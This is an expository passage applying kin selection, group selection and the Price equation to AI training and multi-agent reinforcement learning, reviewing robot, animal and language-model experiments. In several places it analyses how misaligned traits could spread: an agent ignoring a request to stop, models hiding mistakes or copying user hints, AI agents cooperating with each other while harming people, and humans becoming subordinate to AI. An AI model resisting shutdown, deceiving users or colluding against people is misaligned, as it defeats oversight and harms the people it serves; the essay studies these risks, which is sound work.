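The biological disagreement was narrower than the mathematical one. Liao, Rong and Queller defended the importance of relatedness in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (2015). Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, accused them of distorting the 2010 paper. In *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) took the objection to mean that other factors decide which species become eusocial when relatedness is high and constant, and replied that this was obvious from Hamilton's rule.

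Fromhage and colleagues have recently proposed replacing inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which also includes the help an individual receives from others. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, respond that the supposed problems with inclusive fitness come from a misunderstanding, and they warn against counting the same offspring twice. For example, two agents meet, and helping costs the helper 1 and gives the other agent 3. If r is their relatedness, we can credit a helper with the help it tends to receive, 3r, or with the help it gives, weighted by relatedness, which is also 3r. Either way, helping spreads if r is above 1/3. Counting both would wrongly lower the threshold to 1/6.

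### Breeding hens and beetles in groups

Experiments show that selecting groups can produce results that selecting individuals does not. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, a paper about how to reward researchers, explains why breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can backfire. The most productive hens in a coop tend to be the most aggressive, and they peck and cannibalise the others. If a hen lays 1 more egg by bullying her cage-mates, and they lay 3 fewer as a result, breeding from the best layers selects for bullies and lowers the total number of eggs.

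Starting in 1982, William Muir tried a different method on White Leghorn hens. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir 1996) describes how he housed each sire family (the offspring of one father) together in a cage and kept or rejected the whole family. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* adds that each cage held nine birds and that he aimed to improve survival and egg number. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as for unselected hens that lived alone, with no cage-mates to attack them.

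The fall is too large and fast to dismiss, but some of it could have come from changes in conditions between generations, since the unselected hens lived in single cages throughout. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, later made a fairer comparison of the behaviour of selected, unselected and commercial hens in both single and 12-hen cages.

Muir's hen experiment cannot settle the argument between kin and group selection. Cage-mates shared a father, so their relatedness (r) was at least 1/4, and supporters of either theory could claim the result as evidence.

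Michael Wade's earlier experiment on flour beetles avoided this complication by forming the groups at random. He bred from whole groups with large populations in one treatment and small populations in another. Population size changed in the intended direction both times, whereas selecting individuals had no effect. Charles Goodnight found something similar in the plant *Arabidopsis*, where leaf area responded to selection on groups but not on individuals, probably because plants with genes for larger leaves held back their neighbours' growth.

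In all these experiments, people decided which groups would reproduce, so the results are good evidence that breeders can select for group performance but weaker evidence that group selection is strong in the wild. Wade's beetle experiment also shows that group selection does not inherently favor helpfulness, since it produced small populations as well as large ones. A company that kept the AI teams with the highest sales might get agents that worked well together, but it might also get agents that worked together to mislead customers.

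### What undoes cooperation

Large groups make altruism harder to sustain. When groups form at random, an altruist's group contains more altruists on average than a non-altruist's only because it includes the altruist itself. r is therefore 1/n in a group of n, or 0.1 in a group of 10, well below the threshold of 1/3. Helping would spread only in groups of fewer than three. In a pair, though, the helper gets back 1.5 of the 3 units it produces, more than its cost, so it is not making a sacrifice.

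Altruism in larger groups needs something to keep altruists together, and migration separates them. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2018), in *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration*, modelled a population of many equal groups. Groups with higher average fitness leave more descendant groups, fitter members leave more offspring within each group, and then a fraction of all individuals moves to random groups. Altruism always dies out above a critical migration rate. Below a second, lower rate, it can take over completely, and between the two rates it usually coexists with selfishness.

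We can estimate the critical rate for an altruist that gives up 1 unit of payoff to produce 3 for its group. If these payoffs have only small effects on fitness, the usual formula for relatedness in such a model gives a limit of about 12% of individuals moving per generation in groups of 10, and about 1% in groups of 100.

A team of copies of one AI model largely avoids both problems. Its r stays at 1 however large the team grows, unless its members keep learning separately and become different from one another. An open market where agents from many developers meet at random is at the other extreme.

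Competition among relatives can also cancel the benefits of helping. In the two-group example, altruism spread because the more altruistic group could have more offspring. If each group instead had exactly 10 places in the next generation, altruists would still make up 73.8% of one group and 8.6% of the other, but their overall share would fall from 50% to 41.2%. The extra offspring that altruism produced would only displace others from the same group. AI agents would face the same competition if a company ran several teams and always kept one agent from each, however well the team did.

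Wild and West use a model of animals leaving home to show how much this competition can matter. An animal that leaves might die on the way and gains no direct advantage from leaving, but selection can still favour leaving because it frees a place for a relative that stayed behind.

Group selection works best when failed groups disappear entirely and none of their survivors breed in new groups, according to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*. A developer who shut down a badly behaved team of agents but reused some of them elsewhere would weaken the selection.

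### Reciprocity and punishment

Helping can also benefit the helper through reciprocity, as it may for vampire bats that share blood. The helper and its partner must meet again, and the helper must be able to stop helping if the partner gives nothing back. Unlike assortment, reciprocity does not require the partner to carry the same trait or even belong to the same species.

Suppose two agents meet, and after each meeting they meet again with probability q. A reciprocator helps at the first meeting and then copies whatever its partner did last time (tit-for-tat). Two reciprocators gain 2 each per meeting, for an expected total of 2/(1 − q) each. An agent that never helps gains 3 from a reciprocator at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. Among reciprocators, helping therefore does better than never helping if q is greater than 1/3. The threshold for r, which concerns the similarity of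 the partners, is also 1/3.

Reciprocators still have trouble getting started when they are rare, because almost every partner takes their help once and gives nothing back. If q is 0.9, two reciprocators gain 20 each, while a reciprocator loses only 1 to a partner that never helps. A little assortment is then enough for reciprocity to spread from rarity, with reciprocators meeting their own type just 5% more often than chance. Schonmann and colleagues found a similar result for groups, where altruism could spread at relatively low relatedness, and so at relatively high migration, when altruists helped only if enough of their group had helped in earlier rounds.

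Assortment might also sustain cooperation where reciprocity cannot. An agent that starts every task with no memory of past partners cannot return favours or withhold help from cheats, but it can still do well by cooperating if most of its partners are copies of itself.

Punishment works by lowering the fitness of members who don't help. In the group with 8 altruists, a non-altruist had a fitness of 3.4 and an altruist 2.4. If the group took 1.5 from every non-altruist, their fitness would fall to 1.9, below that of the altruists. Even a purely selfish member would then do better by helping, so punishment can sustain helpful behaviour without altruism.

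But punishers usually lose something too, and members who leave punishing to others avoid that loss. A group that uses punishment to get its members to help therefore still has to get some of them to punish. That may be easier, because a punisher can lose very little. Suppose a punisher loses 0.1 to make one non-helper start helping. The group's members then together gain 3 and the new helper loses 1, for a net gain of 2. By Hamilton's rule, punishing spreads if r is above 0.1/2, or 0.05, whereas unforced helping needs an r above 1/3.

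Biologists disagree about how punishment fits into the theory. Kramer and Meunier write that supporters of kin selection expect a whole group to evolve adaptations only when its members have no conflict, as among clones, or when something such as policing has completely suppressed it. Supporters of multilevel selection often count the policing itself as a group adaptation. Both would expect groups that can restrain their selfish members to cooperate more.

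### Cooperation that stops at the edge of the group

Selection between groups rewards success relative to other groups, which a group can achieve by helping its own members or by harming its rivals. Kramer and Meunier note that altruistic groups might win by being more productive or by doing better in direct confrontations. Researchers who apply group selection to human culture often picture it as the result of something like war.

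In the two-group example, selection can favor harming the other group as strongly as helping one's own. The average altruist's own group is 68% altruist, so the other group is only 32% altruist. For the average non-altruist, the figures are reversed. An altruist's relatedness to outsiders is therefore −0.36, so outsiders are less likely than chance to share its trait. Replacing the help with an attack that lowers the attacker's fitness by 1 and the other group's by 3 would be a case of spite. Hamilton's rule gives −0.36 × −3 − 1 = +0.08 for this attack, the same advantage that helping had.

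Spite works here because there are only two groups. If there were 10 similar groups, an attacker's relatedness to a random outsider would be only about −0.04, and the attack would no longer spread, because most of the benefit from weakening one rival would go to the other eight. Attacks that seize resources benefit the attackers directly, however many rivals there are. On this reasoning, hostility is most likely where a few large blocs compete or where the winners can take what the losers had.

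The theory gives some support to Hendrycks's worry that AI systems might cooperate with each other but not with people. People carry no version of an agent's trait, so r is 0. A tendency to help them therefore spreads only if some of the benefit comes back to the agent or its copies.

The same reasoning suggests that selection among AI systems would produce indifference to people more readily than hatred of them. With r at 0, an attack on people that lowers the agent's fitness by 1 and brings it no benefit will also die out. But an agent that gained even slightly by harming people would spread, however large the harm, and a group of agents that cooperated well would be better able to do that harm.

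People can change this by making the agents' success depend on what people gain. Muir kept or rejected whole cages of hens, and a developer could similarly keep or reject mixed teams of people and AI agents according to their joint results. An agent that gave up 1 so that a human team-mate gained 3 would raise the team's total by 2, and would be copied when the team was kept. Shared reward may have a similar effect within a single training run. Hendrycks doubts that mixed groups would win an open competition against groups of AI systems alone, but a developer who controls the copying does not have to hold such a competition. A mixed team could still benefit by harming anyone whose gains and losses the developer did not count.

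## What exactly is selected when a network is trained

The four positions disagree partly because they concern different things. Hendrycks writes about AI systems spreading through an economy, Boudry and Friederich mostly about models that developers choose to keep, and Mallen about patterns inside a single network. A trait can do well in one of these populations and badly in another. For example, hiding mistakes might earn a model high reward in training but later drive away customers.

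### Five candidates

Anything that varies, passes on its features and differs in success meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. At least five things in AI development meet them to some degree.

| Unit | What varies | What carries over | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sampled answer** | The words or actions the model happens to produce | Everything, since the same answer always has the same features | A higher probability |
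| **Pattern inside the network** | Which patterns drive the behaviour on a given attempt | Most of the pattern, since each update is small | More influence on behaviour |
| **Whole policy** | Separate training runs, and versions saved during a run | All the weights, if developers copy them | Release, or use as the starting point for another model |
| **System prompt** | The wording | The text, apart from edits | Reuse |
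| **Product line** | The designs and data of rival products | Code, data and often weights | Continued use and investment |

Reinforcement learning acts most directly on sampled answers. In evolutionary terms, the population is every answer the model could give to every prompt, and each answer's share is its probability. An answer ends once the model has written it, so any lasting drive would have to belong to something that persists between answers, such as a pattern in the network.

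To watch two such patterns compete, Jou Barzdukas and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. In their paper, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, each question was labeled A or B. "Alice" answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions, while "Bob" did the opposite. At first the model answered as each character about half the time.

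The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to A questions only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. Alice took over completely, and accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions but fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the two sets were identical apart from the labels. The original model had scored about 65%, so training had mostly selected between existing patterns rather than taught the model anything new.

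In another version, the labels were years. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it still did poorly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. A pattern's fitness depended only on the tasks used in training. By the same logic, a pattern that helps people in training and exploits them elsewhere is as fit as one that always helps. But the researchers deliberately put the patterns in this experiment into the model and labeled them clearly. In ordinary models, patterns may overlap so much that nobody could separate them.

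Whole policies compete when developers train several models, or save several versions of one, and keep the best. A training run has only one policy at a time, so whole policies do not compete within it.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation. The developer can change the prompt without changing the model's weights, and can keep the same prompt when switching to a new model. But the same words may affect the new model differently. Suppose the instruction "put the team first" makes one model help its team-mates 90% of the time and its successor only 60%. Helping would then fall by 30 percentage points even if every copy of the prompt survived. In the Price equation, this fall would come under transmission, not selection.

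Product lines fit Lewontin's conditions least well. A company may retrain a model for years, keeping whatever works, but such a system accumulates improvements without leaving offspring. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) calls this "persistence without descent". A model with public weights is closer to a reproducing lineage, since many developers can make their own modified copies.

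### Humans and AI as one unit

Rainey studies how things that used to reproduce separately begin to reproduce together and so become a new evolutionary individual. The complex cells of animals and plants, for example, began as a partnership between two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

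Outside conditions can start this process before the partners have evolved any way of staying together. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) illustrates this with an experiment on bacteria. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of these communities and used each one to start two new ones. The green bacteria grew faster, so when the researchers chose communities at random, green had taken over completely after 35 cycles. When they chose the communities with the most even mix, both colours survived because selection among communities outweighed selection within them.

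Rainey argues that a law could do the same for people and AI. If every child had to receive an AI device with the contents of a parent's device copied onto it, children would resemble their parents in both their genes and their AI, and selection could act on the combination. He thinks such a transition could happen soon. A problem with this version is that people take decades to reproduce while software can change within months, so the AI a child ended up using might have little in common with the parent's.

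Businesses could change faster. According to *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, companies vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. They could do so if an AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, because someone could copy the system into a new company with new staff. Competition would then favour combinations of business and AI that copied themselves reliably. Rainey expects that such companies would select and train people to comply with the AI's decisions.

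Sharing a fate with AI would not necessarily protect people. If a combination spreads according to its total success, how the partners divide the gains doesn't affect its spread. As in the mixed teams of people and AI, an agent that gains 3 by taking 1 from its human partner adds 2 to the total, the same as an agent that helps its partner. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. He acknowledges that this analysis is speculative.

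### The Price equation for reinforcement learning

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Adil Soubki, Elizabeth Tan and Miles Cranmer treat sampled answers as the population and derive the Price equation for them. Let z be the amount of some trait in an answer. For example, z could be 1 if the answer agrees with the user's suggestion and 0 if it doesn't. Let w be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before, so an answer that becomes 20% more probable has a w of 1.2. The derivation has four steps:

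1. Before the update, the average trait value is E(z), where E means the average over all answers, weighted by their old probabilities.
2. After the update, each answer counts w times as much, and its trait value may have changed by Δz. The new average is therefore E(w(z + Δz)).
3. Subtracting the old average gives a change of E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz).
4. Probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the update, so the average of w is 1. This makes E(wz) − E(z) equal to the covariance of w and z.

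The result is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

This is the equation from biology with an average fitness of 1. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is zero for any trait that depends only on the prompt and the answer, since, for example, an answer that agrees with the user still agrees after the update. It may not be zero for traits measured inside the network, because training can change how the network represents them.

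Biologists and computer scientists have also worked in the other direction, from selection to learning. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) derives gradient-based training methods from the Price equation, which it describes as "foundational, albeit tautological".

Reward, which does not appear in the equation, affects a trait only by changing the probabilities of the answers that show it, so a trait can spread even if nobody rewards it. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task and half of them succeed. In 10 attempts it ignores a request to stop, and 8 of these succeed because it has more time to finish. An update then makes each successful attempt 1.2 times as probable and each failed attempt 0.8 times as probable. The share of attempts in which the agent ignores the request rises from 10% to 11.2%, since 8 × 1.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 11.2. Many such updates could make this self-protective habit common.

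A helpful habit could spread in the same way. Suppose that in those 10 attempts the agent instead warned another agent about a fault, and that 8 succeeded because looking for faults also improved its own work. Warnings would also rise to 11.2%. If warnings took up time and only 2 of the 10 attempts succeeded, warnings would fall to 8.8%. The covariance depends on which habits accompany success in a particular set of tasks, so selfish habits have no built-in advantage.

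If no possible answer shows a trait, z is always 0 and so is the covariance, which means the update cannot make the trait more common. In practice, a language model gives almost every answer at least a tiny probability, but training cannot reward or penalise a trait's consequences until the trait appears in the samples used for training. A trait that appears in one answer in a million would probably never appear in a run of 12,800 answers.

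Training can still indirectly make a trait more likely before the model has shown it, because the same weights produce many different behaviours. For example, training could not reward an elaborate plan to deceive a grader until the model had tried one, but it could strengthen simpler tricks that made such a plan more likely.

### Testing the equation

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer first tested their equation on a policy stored as a table, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward. They also gave some actions a trait that had no effect on reward but was either more or less common among the high-quality actions.

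Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. The equation matched these changes exactly, as it must when every probability is known. When the change was instead estimated from at least 64 sampled actions per update, the final estimate was within about 0.005 of the true change in the trait's share.

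They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. A typical question was (36 + 22) × 6, with four options and a hint such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and a sixth condition had no hints. They ran each condition three times, with 12,800 sampled answers per run.

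To test whether the model had learned to follow hints, the researchers gave it 512 questions with two different wrong hints for each. They measured how much more often it chose a wrong option when the hint pointed to that option than when the hint pointed to another wrong one. A score of 0 means the hint made no difference, and 1 means the model always copied it.

| How often training hints were right | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
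|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The Price equation accounted for these changes closely. In every condition, its average estimate at the end of training was within 0.016 of the measured change.

Doing the arithmetic would have earned more reward than copying the hints, at least when hints were right only half the time. Models trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly when shown no hint. But copying those hints earns twice as much reward as guessing among four options, and it is probably easier to learn than arithmetic. A hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, which may be why copying did not spread in that condition.

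Soubki and colleagues call traits like this "hitchhikers" because the reward does not target them. Hint-following is a borderline case, since copying a good hint directly causes a correct answer. The trait in the table experiment is a clearer example because it had no effect on reward.

A third experiment tracked 15 features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base as it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. The researchers chose five that were most active in correct answers, five most active in wrong answers and five that had little connection with correctness. Over 20 updates, the correct-answer features generally became more active and the wrong-answer features less active. The equation's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes.

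To keep the transmission part at zero, the researchers froze the layers of the network that produced these features, which they admit may be impractical in ordinary training. They also say the equation can be used to account for a change but not to forecast it, because calculating how much selection contributed requires the probabilities after the update.

If a harmful trait is spreading, one proposal is to subtract a penalty for it from the reward. This requires developers to know which trait to measure, and it could favour versions of the trait that the measurement misses.

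### Helping as a learning update

The running example can also be written as a learning update. Suppose one agent helps with probability p and the other with probability q. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3, so the first agent's expected payoff is −p + 3q. The derivative of this payoff with respect to p is −1, whatever the value of q. If the agent's reward is its own payoff, training therefore pushes p down regardless of what the other agent does.

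Now suppose that the agent's reward also includes a share s of the other agent's payoff, which is 3p − q. The total is:

reward = −p + 3q + s(3p − q)

Raising p now changes the reward at a rate of 3s − 1, so training makes helping more common if s is greater than 1/3. A standard policy-gradient update multiplies this rate by p(1 − p), as in the replicator equation for two types. If p is 0.5, this product is −0.25 when s is 0 and +0.125 when s is 0.5.

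The threshold is the same as in Hamilton's rule, but relatedness (r) describes who tends to interact with whom, while s is a number that a designer writes into the reward. When s is above 1/3, helping increases the helper's own reward. As when a breeder selects for helping, it is therefore not evolutionary altruism and could come from any motive.

Agents can also exchange rewards. If each agent keeps a share k of its own payoff and gives the rest to the other, helping increases the helper's total reward when 3(1 − k) is greater than k, or when k is below 3/4. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) also finds a threshold of 3/4 for a two-player prisoner's dilemma.

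Willis, Du and colleagues measured this threshold in more complex simulated games in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025). They first trained agents to maximise their own rewards, then made them share more and more of those rewards. In one game with seven agents harvesting apples, the group's average total reward was 295 when each agent kept a third of its own reward. The average rose to 540 when each kept 29%, and sharing more did not raise it further. At 29%, every other agent's harvest counted 0.4 times as much towards an agent's reward as its own harvest did.

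### Rewards weighted by kinship

A designer can also let s vary with how closely two agents are related. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) is an early example, with simulated animals that moved around a grid, gathered food, fought and reproduced. At each step, an agent's reward was the number of agents alive, each weighted by the fraction of its genes shared with the rewarded agent. A final reward at death reflected how well the agent's genes would survive afterwards.

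In the simpler of two environments, any two agents were either genetically identical members of the same family or unrelated. The agents first learned to attack everyone they met. As they became better at finding food and reproducing, they met more relatives, and violence within families peaked. They then learned to recognise relatives and spare them. Eventually, old infertile agents let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food. The population grew, although the average lifespan fell.

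This self-sacrifice is striking, but the reward already included the survival of relatives. The experiment is good evidence that agents can discover ways to help kin when they are rewarded for their kin's success, but it gives no reason to expect kinship to enter the reward by itself. Abrantes and colleagues remark that their reward is "given by God" and is possible only in a simulation.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, tested the idea in a simpler setting. They gave each of 64 learning agents a different set of six genes and had them play prisoner's dilemmas with one another. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by the fraction of genes they shared. Agents could recognise individual partners but could not see their genes.

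The agents learned to help the partners that Hamilton's rule predicts. If helping had a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, for example, they would help partners who shared at least three of their six genes. Without the kinship term, every agent learned to defect. In a second experiment, agents could not tell partners apart, but those in the same community had identical genes. The agents cooperated more when they had fewer links to other communities.

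### Copies with the same weights

Two copies of a model have a relatedness of 1 when developers keep or discard the whole model. Even so, whether training copies together teaches them to help each other depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit.

Suppose both copies help with probability p and choose independently. Each has an expected payoff of −p + 3p = 2p, so both would gain if their shared policy helped more often. In a standard update, however, the algorithm separately compares the reward assigned to each action with the average, then adds up the results and changes the shared weights.

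| Reward assigned to each action | Push from first copy's actions | Push from second copy's actions | Total push on helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| That copy's own payoff | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| The joint payoff of both copies | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 + 3 = 2 | +4 |

Crediting each copy with only its own payoff teaches defection. When the first copy helps, its own payoff falls by 1 and the second copy's rises by 3. The algorithm attributes that gain to whatever the second copy happened to do, so it counts only the loss when it evaluates helping. If each copy is credited with the joint payoff instead, the algorithm counts both the loss and the gain.

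Identical weights therefore do not guarantee cooperation. When each copy is updated on its own payoff, the result depends on whether the copies' *actions* are correlated. If they choose independently, one copy helping on a particular occasion makes the other no more likely to help, so the relatedness between their sampled actions is 0. Suppose instead that in a fraction f of meetings the copies make the same random choice, both helping or both refusing. Each copy's push would then be 3f − 1, and training on its own payoff would teach helping if f were greater than 1/3.

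Experiments with language models fit this analysis. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models to play against the latest version of themselves. In one game, two players divided coins over ten rounds. In each round, the players' private hands of rock, paper or scissors determined who valued each coin at 10 and who valued it at 1. The players exchanged messages before proposing a split. They could get the highest combined total by telling the truth and giving all the coins to whoever valued them more.

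Models rewarded with their own payoff learned to claim everything and earned 27.5 each per round, while models rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs learned to cooperate and earned 49.9 each, close to the maximum. Own-payoff training also led to greedy play in the other two games and in every model family tested. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models started out more cooperative, but training removed this tendency even though they played ten rounds together and could have learned to return favours.

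The cooperators did badly against agents trained differently. When paired with the greedy agents, they earned 17.5 per round while the greedy agents earned 50.6. Training on the joint payoff had taught them to help, but they had never needed to protect themselves from a partner that did not help back.

Piche and colleagues got better results with a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how much an action's effect on the other player counts. The method gives the agent credit for actions that benefit the other player if the agent has done well in recent rounds, and for actions that harm the other player if it has done badly. This is like a share s that rises and falls with the partner's behaviour and can become negative.

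The resulting agents earned an average of 41.6 each when playing one another, and lost only slightly to greedy agents, 26.2 to 30.0. They were less generous than the cooperators trained on the joint payoff, and took some advantage of them. Training was also unreliable, since two of the eight runs still ended in greedy play.

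## Experiments with robots, simulated animals and learning agents

Researchers can test the shared-gains view more directly on artificial agents than on animals, because they can set how much an agent loses by helping, how much the recipient gains and how closely the agents are related. John Maynard Smith argued more broadly in 1992 that biologists had only ever studied one evolving system, so anyone looking for general laws of evolution would need artificial ones (quoted in Winfield, 2024, *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*).

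### Robots that could share food

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) evolved simulated robots that pushed food items to a white wall. Each arena held eight robots and eight items. A robot that delivered an item could either keep it and earn c points, or share it and earn nothing while the other seven robots split b points equally. One output of the robot's small neural network determined whether it shared, and 33 genes set the strengths of the network's connections.

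Each population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. A robot's chance of passing on its genes was proportional to its points, including any it received from others. The researchers varied relatedness (r) by filling the groups with different mixtures of clones. For example, in a group with three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third, a quarter of the possible pairs of robots were clones, so r was about 0.25. They combined five levels of r, from 0 to 1, with five ratios of cost to benefit, and evolved 20 populations for each combination.

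The robots evolved to share food often whenever relatedness (r) was greater than the ratio of cost to benefit (c/b), and rarely whenever it was smaller, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Unrelated robots hardly ever shared, even when the benefit was 100 times the cost. When r equalled c/b, sharing made no difference to how well a genome spread. In that case the robots shared about half their food on average, as they had at the start, but the level varied far more between populations.

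The rule held even though some assumptions biologists usually make when applying it, such as that mutations have small and independent effects, were not true of the robots. In two treatments the researchers examined closely, at least 40% of the mutations they tried changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. In nearly 60% of cases, a mutation's effect depended on another gene.

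Two other conditions in the design favoured a clean result. The losses and gains from sharing simply added up, so the experiment could not test what happens when the value of help depends on who else is helping. The robots also competed for places in the next generation with the whole population, not only with their group-mates, so competition among relatives could not cancel the benefit of sharing.

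### Teams of clones and teams of strangers

An earlier experiment by the same laboratory, reported in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009), varied both who was in a team and whether selection acted on robots or teams. Each team had ten simulated robots in an arena with six small tokens and four large ones. A robot could push a small token to the target area alone and earn 1 point. A large token needed at least two robots and earned 1 point for every member of the team, including those that had not helped. A large token was therefore worth 10 points to the team, but each robot that pushed it earned no more than it would have from a small one.

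The researchers evolved 100 teams for 300 generations and ran each of four conditions 20 times. The table shows which tokens the best teams collected in greater proportion.

| | Selection of individual robots | Selection of whole teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Teams of clones** | Large | Large |
| **Teams of unrelated robots** | Small | Large |

Either making teammates clones or selecting whole teams was therefore enough to make robots favour the large tokens. But the unrelated robots under team selection were poor foragers, and their teams scored about the same as the unrelated teams that favoured small tokens. Selection was inefficient because a skilled robot could be in a bad team and an unskilled one in a good team. A developer who kept or rejected mixed teams of people and AI agents based on their joint results might have the same problem.

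Among clones, it made no difference whether the researchers selected individual robots or whole teams. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can teach identical copies not to help if each learns only from its own payoff. In evolution, a genome's success depends on the points of all its copies, so the benefit to the copy being helped matters as well as the cost to the helper. Copying whole models according to their results could therefore favour helping where training the same models on their own payoffs would discourage it.

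In a further test, the researchers changed how points were shared partway through evolution. For the first 300 generations, a large token gave 5 points to each of the two robots that moved it, and unrelated robots evolved to favour large tokens. The researchers then divided the same 10 points equally among all ten team members. Cooperation quickly collapsed, and the teams' total scores fell. Some robots still pushed large tokens, but only because their simple controllers could not reliably tell them from small ones.

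Other robot experiments gave similar results. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe robots that could signal the position of food with a light, which also attracted competitors. Related robots evolved to signal, but unrelated ones never did when selection acted on individuals. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* compared robots that always worked with a clone and robots that worked with random partners. Those with random partners evolved to avoid helping. They helped less often than they would have by accident if they could not see their partner.

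### Parents that evolved to feed their young

In the robot experiments, researchers awarded points and copied the genomes that scored well. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) used no points. Its simulation began with 2,000 animals with random neural networks, in a grid where plants grew. Animals spent energy to move, gained it by eating, and died when it ran out. An animal with enough energy could produce one offspring, which inherited a slightly mutated copy of its network. Animals did not learn during their lives, so their behaviour could improve only through evolution.

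An animal could also give a neighbour 20 units of its own energy, as much as it got from one plant. It could see which neighbours were infants and which were its own offspring. Parents and offspring were almost identical genetically, so Hamilton's rule predicts that feeding offspring will spread whenever the energy raises the infant's fitness more than it would have raised the parent's.

The researchers raised the benefit of being fed by making infants slower, worse at eating or less able to get energy from plants, and ran 20 simulations at each setting. Parents evolved to feed their young. They tended to feed more, and to prefer their own offspring more strongly, where being fed added more to an infant's lifespan. This benefit accounted for about 25% of the variation in the amount of feeding and 12% of the variation in the preference for offspring, both measured on a logarithmic scale. To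 calculate the preference, the researchers subtracted the share of encounters in which a parent was facing its own young, so the result doesn't just reflect offspring being close by.

They then tested two explanations for how help reached relatives. In one set of simulations, parents could no longer recognise their offspring. In another, newborns appeared at random places instead of next to their parents. Both changes weakened the link between the benefit of being fed and the amount of feeding, but random birthplaces weakened it considerably more. Being near relatives therefore mattered more than recognising them, which suggests that helping might spread among AI agents that can't identify their own copies, provided they mostly work alongside those copies.

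The measure of benefit compares the lifespans of fed and unfed infants, but an infant that survives longer also has more time to be fed. The researchers did not measure the cost to parents or vary relatedness, so this is a looser test of Hamilton's rule than the robot experiment. They call the feeding altruistic because it uses the parent's energy and does nothing for the parent's own survival, but like other parental care, it is not altruism in the evolutionary sense.

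The experiment is still useful evidence about ecosystem selection, since the animals were not given a goal. Selection produced care for others here, whereas Tierra produced parasites under similarly open conditions. But the animals evolved to care for their own lineage, which gives no reason to expect AI systems in an open ecosystem to care for people.

### Evolving rewards for other agents' success

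The robots and simulated animals inherited fixed behaviour. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) studied agents that learned, and let evolution change what they learned to value. An agent's total reward was its reward from the game plus an inner reward. A very small neural network (the reward network) computed the inner reward from every player's recent rewards from the game. Reinforcement learning changed the agents' behaviour much faster than evolution changed the reward networks.

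Groups of five agents, drawn from a population of 50, played one of two games. In Cleanup, apples grew only if some agents left the apple field to clean a polluted water supply, which earned them nothing. In Harvest, apples grew back only if agents left enough of them unpicked. In both games, agents had an incentive to let others make the sacrifice.

The researchers compared random groups with groups sorted by recent cooperativeness. In Cleanup, they ranked agents by time spent cleaning. In Harvest, they counted an agent as more cooperative if it had earned less than the group's average. They also compared groups in which each agent had its own reward network with groups in which all five agents shared one.

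| Reward network | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Almost no reward in Cleanup; early exhaustion of the apples in Harvest |
| None | Sorted | No better |
| One for each agent | Random | No better in Cleanup; moderately better in Harvest |
| One for each agent | Sorted | High group reward in both games |
| One for the whole group | Random | High group reward in both games |

When each agent had its own reward network, evolution copied the networks of the agents that earned the most in the game. In random groups, a network that made its agent do the cleaning helped four other players, most of whom had different networks. Sorting solved this problem by grouping cooperative agents together. But sorting had no effect without reward networks, probably because agents still learned to pursue only their own apples.

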